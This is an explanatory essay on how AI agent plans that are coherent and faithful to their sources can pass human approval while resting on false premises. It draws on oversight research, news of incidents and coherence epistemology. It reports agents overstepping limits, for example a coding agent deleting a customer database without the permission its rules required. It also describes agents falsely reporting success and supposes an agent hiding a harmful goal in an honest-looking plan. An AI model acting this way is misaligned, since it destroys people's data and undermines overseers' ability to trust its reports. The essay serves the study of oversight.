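# Why coherent and well-grounded agent outputs can evade human oversight

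## What is a reviewer asked to judge when an agent proposes an action?

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools, with some freedom in how it reaches a goal. Agents edit code, file expenses and change databases, and the organisations that use them often require a person to read and approve a proposed action before the agent takes it. A plan can be clear, consistent and faithful to its sources but still lead to harm because something in those sources is false, and a reviewer who examines only the plan will not see the problem.

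### From a goal to an action

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person. In the post's example, an agent submits expenses from a business trip. It transcribes a photo of each receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

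A tool call is a request the agent makes to other software. The result, such as a policy document or an error message, goes into the agent's context, which is all the material in front of it when it decides, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and stored notes. The agent can use only this context and what the underlying model learned in training. For example, it reads a record about a disk rather than observing the disk directly. Information about the world passes through a chain of records and tools before it reaches the agent's plan, and "upstream" means earlier in that chain. An upstream error looks like any other fact when it enters the context.

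### Points of review

People can intervene before, during or after this loop. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the word "steering" for setting limits, permissions and instructions before the agent starts. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent runs and often includes mandatory stops for approval. In post-hoc auditing, people review the outputs and logs after the work is finished.

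Agent systems differ in how often a person must act. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, sets out four levels: a human approves every action, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, it stops only at critical steps, or it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval points in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined. Some products let the user approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic added such a mode to its coding agent because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts about single actions.

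Reviewers often get too little information about the action they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Full logs, by contrast, can give reviewers too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while working on a puzzle about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. IMDA advises short, clear requests for this reason. Research on scalable oversight also develops methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

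According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a reviewer at an approval point needs to know what the user allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Conventional approval prompts give only part of this information, while a chronological log contains all of it but leaves the reviewer to piece it together. Even a reviewer who does this correctly could still not know whether the facts the agent collected are true.

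Practitioners' own accounts have a similar gap. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the agent's environment. They understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs.

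### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage costs by deleting whatever company policy allows. The agent queries the inventory, a database of the company's volumes (units of rented disk space), and finds an entry that lists volume V as 4,000 gigabytes and unused since March. The agent reads the policy, which allows the deletion of unused volumes, and looks up the price, 8 cents per gigabyte per month. In June it proposes deleting V, citing the inventory entry and the policy.

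In April, however, engineers migrated the company's backups onto V, and nobody updated the inventory. V now holds live backups, but none of this is in the agent's context.

As an argument, the plan runs:

1. The task calls for deleting every volume that costs money and that policy allows the agent to delete.
2. Policy allows the deletion of any unused volume.
3. V costs $320 a month.
4. V is unused.

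Therefore, the task calls for deleting V.

Each numbered line is a premise, a claim about the world that must be true for the plan's action to be right. Logicians judge such an argument in two ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. In the encyclopedia's example, every toaster is made of gold and anything golden can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. That argument is valid, but nobody would act on it because its premises are absurd. The storage plan also has a valid form and a false premise, but that premise, "V is unused", is an ordinary thing to read in an inventory.

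Premise 4 is a corrupted premise, meaning one that was already false when the agent wrote the plan, whether through error, age, a fault or intent. Here the cause was age, since the claim was true in March but stopped being true in April.

The agent observed that the inventory lists volume V as unused, and the plan cites this listing, which anyone can confirm by opening the inventory. But the deletion depends on premise 4, that V really is unused, which the agent never observed and which is false. The plan assumes, without stating it, that the inventory is right about V.

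Status reports in software work have the same gap. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten code fixes that a live multi-agent system had reported making. Four failed a mechanical check for the named piece of code and the place that calls it. Ten cases from one system cannot establish a general error rate, but they show that a system can report success when it has not succeeded.

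The agent may not have claimed certainty. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are supposed to give some grounds for it. Many plans are inductive at this step. Inventories are usually right, so V is probably unused. That can be good reasoning, but the reviewer still can't tell whether V is one of the exceptions, and if it is, the deletion will destroy the backups.

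The plan is coherent, meaning that its parts agree with and support one another, and grounded, meaning that the agent's context supports the plan's claims. Developers have metrics to score groundedness in this sense, but it does not require the context to be true. The plan would have been just as coherent and grounded if V had been empty.

Agents can reach the same state without any faulty record. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of failures in long tasks, has a category for false assumptions that the agent itself introduces, such as belief in a software interface that does not exist. The agent commits to the assumption early, reuses it over many steps, and drifts from its real environment while remaining internally consistent. The storage agent instead reported its source faithfully.

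### Surface checks and premise checks

Suppose a conscientious reviewer now takes up the proposal to delete V.

- Is it clear? It names one volume and one action.
- Is it within policy? Policy allows the deletion of unused volumes, and the plan gives V as unused.
- Does the citation hold up? The reviewer opens the inventory and finds the entry, exactly as the plan reports it.
- Is the saving correct? 4,000 gigabytes at 8 cents comes to $320 a month.

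The action also fits the task. It is risky because nobody can undo it, but that is why the proposal came to a person. The checkpoint has worked as IMDA recommends, and the reviewer approves.

A more elaborate rubric gives the same result. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of AI judges that score an agent's run without a reference answer. The judges measure goal fulfilment, plan quality, tool choice, adherence to the plan, correctness of tool calls, logical consistency and efficiency. On one benchmark they identified 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked. But they test logical consistency by checking whether each step is supported by prior context and reasoning, and every step of the storage plan is. The rubric also leaves out the quality of the tools because the agent doesn't control it, and a stale inventory would presumably be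 left out for the same reason. The efficiency measure penalises superfluous tool calls, so an agent that inspected V itself might even lose marks.

All of these are surface checks, which a reviewer can complete by reading only the output and its context. A premise check compares a premise with evidence from outside the agent's context. For V, that means querying the storage system to find out which machines are using the volume and when one of them last wrote to it. The storage system is the source of record for this question, meaning the system or observation that settles the facts, rather than a copy or description of them.

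Agents do not reliably make this comparison unprompted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work by Sheng and colleagues in which agents act on a claim found in a file or log without checking current evidence. Developers can build the comparison into the system. In *ACCORD* (2026), a second agent inspects every action that would change the first agent's environment before it runs, sending read-only queries to the environment where needed. The action goes ahead only if its arguments match what the environment exposes, its references are unambiguous, and it respects the task's constraints.

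A premise check can fail when the second source contains the same error as the first. A monthly cost report compiled from the inventory would also show V as unused, as would any other report compiled from it. The reviewer needs an independent source, one whose errors have different causes from those of the source being checked, such as the backup team's job schedule. Auditors also need independent sources when they review an action after it has been taken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log records three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but cannot reveal that one is missing.

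Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a verifier should look for evidence that refutes an action rather than evidence that supports it. In their hypothetical example, an agent is told to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. It correctly confirms the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Similarly, in the storage case, a reviewer who asks the inventory's owner whether the entry for V is genuine will get a truthful yes that doesn't help them judge the action.

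### Other ways to reach the same deletion

A false premise is easy to confuse with other faults that could also make the company lose its backups, but a careful reader can do more about some of these faults than others.

| Fault | How it would look in the storage case | Can careful reading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | The plan notes that policy allows the deletion of unused volumes and that V is expensive, and concludes that the agent should delete V. It never claims that V is unused. | Yes, from the plan alone. |
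| Invented citation | The plan cites an inventory entry for V, and the inventory contains no such entry. | Yes, if the reader opens the inventory. |
| Harmful goal | The agent, or the person instructing it, wants the backups gone. | Yes where the instructions or the plan reveal the aim, and often not where someone has hidden it. |
| False premise | The inventory lists V as unused, and V holds live backups. | No. Reading may raise a suspicion, but only outside evidence can settle it. |

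An agent with a well-hidden harmful goal could know about the migration, leave it out, and submit the plan quoted above, word for word. A reviewer cannot tell this deception from an honest mistake by reading the plan, but checking V stops the deletion in both cases.

Whether a reviewer becomes suspicious depends on what the request shows. It can help to show provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and how it reached the agent. A reviewer who sees that the entry for V dates from March, and remembers the April migration, has good reason to stop. IMDA advises training reviewers to recognise common failures, including agents that refer to outdated policies, and an old date is one of the few visible signs of that. But a request short enough to digest may leave out the date, and even an entry with a recent date may be wrong if a faulty scan wrote it.

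Some false premises leave no sign in an agent's output. A researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed gave the example of an agent that might label video frames of a walking fly. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, and MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent assumes the numbering matches when it passes data between them, it will attach every label to the wrong frame. The code will run without errors, and the resulting plot will still look like a fly walking.

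## Where do false premises come from, and what has happened when people acted on them?

An error can enter at any step between a fact and an agent's plan. Someone may record the fact wrongly, a tool may fetch the wrong record, or the model may misinterpret what the tool returned or fill a gap by guessing. Where the error enters determines whether a reviewer can find the truth by reading the agent's context. The truth may be there and the agent has misread it, or the context may hold only the false version or nothing on the point.

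### Five origins

The storage agent relied on an inventory entry that had been accurate but had become outdated. Other records are wrong from the start because someone made a typing error or confused two similar names.

A model can also misread accurate data. Suppose that in June an agent looks up when a machine last wrote to a disk and finds the date 03/06. The log puts the day first, as is usual in most of Europe, so the date is 3 June and the disk is in use. An agent that reads the date in the American order will conclude that the disk has been idle since 6 March. A reviewer who opens the log and knows its format can find the mistake. The mistake is harder to find once the agent has written "idle since March" in its notes, because later steps rely on the notes and a reviewer who compares the plan with them will find that they agree.

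Some premises are assumptions an agent makes about its environment without any source. It may assume that two systems use the same time zone or, as in the example of the walking fly, that two programming languages number video frames the same way. Agents rarely write these assumptions into their plans, so a reviewer has nothing to look up and will notice an assumption only if they think to ask about it unprompted.

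Tools and sensors can fail while appearing to work. If a query to a storage system times out and the software returns an empty list instead of an error, an agent that asked which machines use a disk will conclude that none do. The result is seconds old and comes from the right system, so checking its date and source won't reveal the fault. The same problem occurred on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost its antenna signal and began estimating the ship's position.

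Finally, an outsider can plant false text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

### The agent's own report

Reviewers also act on premises, many of which come from the agent. A manager who releases software because an agent reported that the tests passed is relying on that report, as the storage agent relied on the inventory. The re-examined code fixes described earlier show that such reports can be false.

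A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile six months of invoices. The file for May is missing, so the agent reconciles the other five months and reports that all the invoices it examined match the payments. A reader who knows only the assignment will assume that it examined all six months. Someone who checked each sentence of the report against the agent's context would find no error, because the false claim is the reader's own assumption. So the lack of any reported problem doesn't show that the agent had none.

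### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app had several outages in about a week. According to Amazon, one of them began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The false premise was a conclusion the tool drew about Amazon's systems. Amazon did not specify in its statement what the wiki covered or what the engineer then did. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool did more than repeat an old sentence, so both the wiki and the model may have contributed to the error. The action was the engineer's own, since Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

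In Amazon's account, the only apparent check was the engineer's judgment, and the engineer accepted the advice. Amazon also said its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. The statement leaves out how the mistake was discovered. Presumably the outage revealed it, and engineers then traced the outage back to the advice and the wiki.

Amazon published this account to rebut reporting by the Financial Times, which Roytburg (2026) summarises in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The newspaper described four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. It had seen two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference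 before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report on a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use them, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims.

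The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon was discussing a few recent outages, while the deleted phrase referred to a pattern over several months. "GenAI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", because it could include a change an engineer made by hand on a tool's advice. How often AI contributed to outages is still in dispute. Amazon is the only source for the detail about the wiki, and it had an interest in blaming an old page and a person's mistake rather than the tools it was urging its engineers to use.

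Amazon went further and said the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. An engineer could have read the same wiki and made the same mistake. But someone who opens the page may notice the date of its last edit or recognise the name of a system the company has since replaced, and a tool that turns the page into advice can remove those clues.

### Old intelligence and a school in Iran

During the US campaign against Iran in 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had produced the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, Military Times reported. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the intelligence and had not updated it to show the school. If this is right, the strike rested on a false premise about what stood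 at the coordinates.

The deaths brought the matter to light, but it is unclear which checks the target had passed. Some asked whether a person had verified its accuracy, and they had received no official explanation when Military Times wrote about the case.

Suspicion fell on AI at first, but Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Who is right matters little for where false premises come from, because an outdated record misleads a human planner and a machine in the same way, and removing the AI would not have added the school to the file.

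### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst in a special operations command had got the false premise, the identity of the cargo, from an AI chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

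Accounts of what the analyst gave the chatbot differ. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says the analyst asked it to analyse the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) says the analyst used intelligence related to the manifest, and the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other transmissions). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* agrees with Schuler on this point. The more detailed version in these two articles is probably closer to CNN's.

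The difference affects how easily someone could have caught the mistake. If the chatbot had the manifest, a colleague could have checked the answer against it. If it had only fragments of intelligence about the manifest, a colleague would have had to repeat the analysis, and even a perfect analysis might not have shown what was on board.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot misread its material or went beyond it. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that has no basis in the model's sources, and says the conclusion was made up. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces paragraphs of CNN's article that describe the error more cautiously, saying the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. That wording best fits a misreading of real data, but invention remains possible.

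A plan to intercept and board the ship followed. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air.

The analyst did not detect the error in the chatbot's conclusion, and used AI a second time to put the findings into the format of a standard intelligence report. Schuler notes that this familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated the report as accurate, so the plan to board seemed grounded to them because the report supported it.

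Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. This was a premise check, because the officials examined the intelligence the report was based on. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains why they looked. The military's procedures worked, though very late, if every boarding requires such an examination, but the outcome owed a good deal to luck if one officer just happened to be curious.

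The evidence for this account is thin at one important point, because CNN's sources were anonymous and only one of them called the report "entirely false". CNN also could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately answer a request either. Still, four people described the episode to CNN, and it is hard to explain why the military would call off an operation already under way if it still trusted the report.

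The story changed in retelling. In the CNN text that Slashdot carries, officials discovered that AI had helped produce a report the analyst had put together. In The Jerusalem Post's later article, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst made the discovery. Someone who read only the later article would credit the analyst with a check that, in CNN's account, officials made on the analyst's work.

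According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. They did not say how many such errors there had been.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Rental companies temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

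The agent's beliefs when it acted are harder to establish. Crane asked it for an explanation and quoted the answer. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had decided to delete a database volume to "fix" a credential mismatch, a conflict over the keys or passwords that let one program use another. It said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

This answer gives the agent's purpose but not what it believed the volume contained. The agent may have mistaken the volume for a disposable copy, a false premise that checking the contents would have exposed. It may instead have worked out that the volume held live data and deleted it anyway, or never considered what the volume held. Crane's quotation is consistent with all three possibilities.

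The agent's answer also calls for caution because a language model explaining an earlier action writes a new text from the material in its context, which by then includes the damage and the question. The explanation may be accurate, but it is not a record of how the model chose the action. People who cite the agent's confession to explain the incident are therefore relying on a premise that the agent supplied.

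PocketOS had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but the agent did not follow it. Unlike the storage agent, it submitted no plan for approval. The outage exposed the deletion. If the agent had asked for permission, a person would at least have seen that it proposed to delete a database to fix a credentials problem, and might have refused for that reason alone. But someone who wrongly believed the volume was disposable might have agreed.

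### The Kiro outage, where permissions were the main issue

An earlier outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, resembles the PocketOS case, but the public accounts point to a different fault. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a live system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one region of mainland China.

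Nobody has identified a false premise in this case. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts a Financial Times report that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

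Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. The tool may have assumed, without testing it, that nobody would notice a short interruption, or that recreating the environment would be quick. Or it may have had every fact right and given too little weight to the disruption. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to stress permissions. The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, one of whom called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

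A colleague who knew that Cost Explorer was in use would have had good reason to object to a proposal to delete and recreate its environment. In the other cases, an outdated page or misidentified cargo would have made the problem harder for a reviewer to see. Mandatory peer review is a sensible response to the Cost Explorer fault, but it would help less with advice drawn from an old wiki, unless the reviewer knew that the wiki was old.

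### What the incidents cannot show

These cases became public because something went badly wrong, or nearly did, and because AI was involved or people suspected it was. Other cases go unreported, such as when a reviewer checks an old record and rejects a plan, or when an agent acts on a false premise and does no harm, or does harm that people blame on something else. The accounts also come largely from anonymous sources and from a company defending its products.

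For these reasons the incidents give no rate. The number of cases that reach the press depends on several quantities, all of them unknown:

reported cases = *N* × *p* × *m* × *h* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of actions that AI systems propose or advise, *p* is the share that rest on a false premise, *m* is the share of those that reviewers miss, *h* is the share of missed cases that do visible harm, and *r* is the share of harmful cases that journalists report. Suppose *N* is one million, and *h* and *r* are each 10%. If 1% of the actions rest on a false premise and reviewers catch 90% of those, ten cases reach the press. If only 0.1% rest on a false premise and reviewers catch none, ten cases still reach the press. These figures are invented, but they show that the same number of reported incidents can occur whether review is excellent or useless.

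The list is also not reliable evidence of which origin is most common. None of these incidents began with a broken sensor or planted text, but a handful of newsworthy cases is too small a sample to suggest that such causes are rare.

None of these incidents exactly matches the storage example, either. In the Amazon retail and ship cases, people acted on a claim from an AI tool. At PocketOS and in the Kiro outage, an agent acted without anyone reviewing a plan first. To measure how often reviewers approve an agent's plan despite a false premise, researchers need experiments in which they know how many of the plans are faulty.

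## Why is a coherent account weak evidence that it is true?

A reviewer has some reason to trust a coherent plan. Detectives and historians are often right to gain confidence when separate accounts agree. But how much they should gain depends on where the accounts came from, and a reader usually can't tell that from the accounts themselves.

### The case for coherence

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, revised 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes a central example from a 1946 book by the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. Any one of them could be lying or mistaken. But there are so many false stories they could tell that several witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a large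 collection several times in a row. The best explanation of the agreement is that the witnesses are telling the truth.

Claims can also support one another without repeating one another. Lewis called a set of claims congruent if each is more probable when the rest are assumed true. Olsson gives the example of a robbery suspect who was at the scene, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. Any two of these facts normally make the third more likely, though they don't prove it.

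Laurence BonJour gave coherence a larger role in 1985. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is another belief, the chain of reasons seems never to end. BonJour answered with coherentism, the view that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into that system. He also thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were truthful, even if no witness had any credibility individually, whereas Lewis held that each report must be at least slightly credible by itself.

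Critics of coherentism ask how coherence, a property internal to a set of beliefs, can reveal anything about the world outside it. They add that for any coherent system, one can imagine an equally coherent one that contradicts it. If the inventory had listed volume V as in use, the storage agent could have written an equally coherent plan for keeping it. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to observation.

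### What three agreeing reports are worth

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of agreement. Let *t* be the chance that a source reports a claim if the claim is true, and *f* the chance that it reports the claim if the claim is false. Suppose the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report says nothing more about what another will report. Each report then multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, and for *n* agreeing reports:

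posterior odds = prior odds × (*t*/*f*)^*n*

Suppose 20% of the company's volumes are unused, so the prior odds that V is unused are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a typical record lists 90% of unused volumes as unused, but wrongly lists 30% of the volumes in use as unused. Then *t*/*f* is 3. One report that V is unused raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. Three independent reports raise them to 0.25 × 3³ = 6.75, a probability of 0.87.

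Three copies of one page provide no more evidence than the page alone, because they will agree with it whether or not V is unused. The probability therefore stays at 0.43.

A reader often doesn't know whether the reports are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all three share one source. If V is unused, the chance of three agreeing reports is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.9, or about 0.81. If V is in use, the chance is half of 0.3³ plus half of 0.3, or about 0.16. The ratio is close to 5, and the probability that V is unused is about 0.55.

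That is less than 0.65, the midpoint between 0.87 and 0.43, because agreement is a sign of copying. Independent sources with these error rates often disagree, while copies never do, so three matching reports raise the chance of a shared source from 50% to about 72%. More agreement can lower the probability that V is unused further. It falls to 0.51 with ten unanimous reports, because ten independent records would all list an unused volume correctly only about a third of the time.

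| Reports that V is unused | Probability that V is unused |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One | 0.43 |
| Three, independent | 0.87 |
| Three copies of one page | 0.43 |
| Three, with an even chance that all share one source | 0.55 |
| Ten, with an even chance that all share one source | 0.51 |
| Any number, independent, from sources with *t* = *f* | 0.20 |

The bottom row bears on the dispute between Lewis and BonJour. If a source is as likely to report a false claim as a true one, *t*/*f* is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. Agreement can therefore strengthen credibility only where some already exists. Michael Huemer made an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in later work.

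Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, points out that coherentists, who deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, can still accept that a witness has some credibility. If Roche is right, the proof refutes BonJour's claim about witnesses but not coherentism itself. Even then, anyone who relies on agreement needs credible sources.

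Lewis's example is also unusually favourable, because *f* is tiny when a false witness could tell any of a thousand stories. Many premises in an agent's plan are yes-or-no matters, such as whether a volume is in use, so two mistaken records can easily contain the same mistake.

### A plan, its summary and its rationale

Suppose the storage agent submits a plan, a one-paragraph summary for the approval screen, and a rationale for deletion. All three describe V as unused, but the agent wrote them from the same inventory entry, so they are not three independent confirmations, though a reviewer may feel that they are. With the figures above, the reviewer's confidence that V is unused should be 0.43, not 0.87, and it should stay at 0.43 if the agent adds a risk assessment and a list of frequently asked questions. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) make the general point in *An Impossibility Result for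 Coherence Rankings* that a reader cannot distinguish sources that act in unison from a single source.

The agreement between the documents is some evidence that the agent copied the entry faithfully, because they might have contradicted one another if it had misread the entry while writing one of them. A contradiction is more useful to the reviewer. If the plan dates V's last use to March and the summary dates it to May, at least one of them is wrong, and the reviewer can see this without consulting another source. Reading for coherence can therefore give a reviewer reasonable grounds to reject a plan, but it is a poor way to confirm that the plan is correct.

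### The impossibility results

Suppose now that the witnesses really are independent and credible. One might expect that the better their claims fit together, the more likely the claims are to be true. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe coherence in roughly this way, as a property that raises confidence when other things are equal and the sources are independent and partially reliable. Their own impossibility proof limits how far anyone can take the idea. They show that four plausible assumptions cannot all hold:

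- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
- Coherence can belong to a set of claims of any size.
- Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- The more coherent a set is, the more confidence it deserves, other things being equal.

In their main counterexample, three independent and equally reliable sources each report a different claim. Reliability is 1 − *f*/*t*, which is 0 for a useless source and 1 for a perfect one. Two sets of three claims each have a 5% prior probability of being entirely true, but they differ in how they are likely to be wrong.

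| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that exactly one claim is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prior chance that exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Prior chance that all three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all are true, given three reports at reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Chance that all are true, given three reports at reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. When sources are unreliable, a double mistake is a serious possibility, and set B is more vulnerable to it. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true than the other at some level of source reliability.

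Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Nobody knows for certain how reliable the witnesses are, and each new report can change the estimate. Olsson fixes the initial probability that they are reliable and varies the prior probability of the claim. For any measure of coherence that gives the pair different scores under different probabilities, he can choose a probability of reliability at which the higher score goes with the lower chance of truth.

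These proofs show that no score computed from the claims without regard to their sources can always rank the likelier set higher. A reviewer who picks the better-fitting of two proposals may therefore pick the one less likely to be true, even under conditions that favour coherence. The proofs do not affect the witness calculation, and three independent reports are still strong evidence.

### Replies from defenders of coherence

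Some defenders reject a premise of the proofs. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest premise is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Huemer, who now considers his 1997 argument mistaken, objects to the standard definition of independence. Others would hold more factors equal when comparing sets. Olsson, who takes part in the debate he surveys, replies that if they hold enough fixed, coherence will lead to truth by definition. Paul Thagard doubts that probability theory is the right framework for coherence at all.

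Other defenders accept the proofs but argue that coherence is a useful guide even if it sometimes fails. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is lacking. This is plausible, but an agent's plan doesn't meet the conditions. Hartmann and Trpin assume independent sources, which the plan lacks, and the storage reviewer could get more direct evidence by querying the storage system.

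Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated what happens when people use coherence to decide which evidence to believe. Their agents tried to learn the probabilities of related events, such as rain and wet grass, from repeated observations. Some agents accepted every observation, and others rejected any that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting such observations made beliefs more accurate when much of the evidence contained random errors, but it led the agents away from the truth when errors were few or when the evidence was systematically biased.

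Trpin and Justin match these results to two episodes in physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted the result because it clashed with relativity, and investigators later found a faulty cable. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values but dismissed them as outliers, and the correction took decades. An outdated inventory is more like Millikan's figure than like random noise, because every document that draws on it is wrong in the same direction. A reviewer who then found a log showing recent activity on V might discard it as an outlier.

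### Added detail

Detail can make a story more coherent while making it less likely to be true. Two claims together are never more probable than either one alone (the conjunction rule of probability). Suppose the storage agent adds that V held test data for a project that ended in March. The plan now reads better because this detail would explain why nobody uses V. But if V has a 0.43 chance of being unused, and half of all unused volumes held old test data, the fuller story has only about a 0.21 chance of being true.

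The same rule applies to the premises of a plan. If a plan depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, even if nothing in the plan looks doubtful.

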